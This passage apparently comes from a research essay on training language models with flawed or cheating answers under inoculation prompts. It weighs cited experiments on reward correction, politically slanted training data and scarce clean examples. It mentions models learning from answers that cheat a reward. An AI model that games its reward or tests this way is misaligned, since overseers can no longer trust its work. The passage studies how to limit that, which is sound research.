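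This supports using the effect standard to choose the context in which to reinforce an answer, but it is weaker support for rewarding flawed answers. The benefit in these experiments comes from other features of the answers, such as Python syntax. The flaw itself does not seem to teach anything useful, and inoculation limits the damage from it. Wong et al. and Khalifa et al. got better results by correcting the reward or the data when they could identify the cheating reliably.

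Even a clear improvement over ordinary training may not justify training on flawed answers. In another experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles. Stating the slant in each prompt raised the share of even-handed responses after training from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the same model without this training reached 82.0%.

Flawed answers are most useful when they also contain something valuable and clean examples are scarce. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that models trained only on the clean 5% of examples learned much less of the wanted trait than models that also trained on flawed answers under inoculation prompts. The second group came close to models trained on a full set of clean examples, though they still showed more of the unwanted trait.
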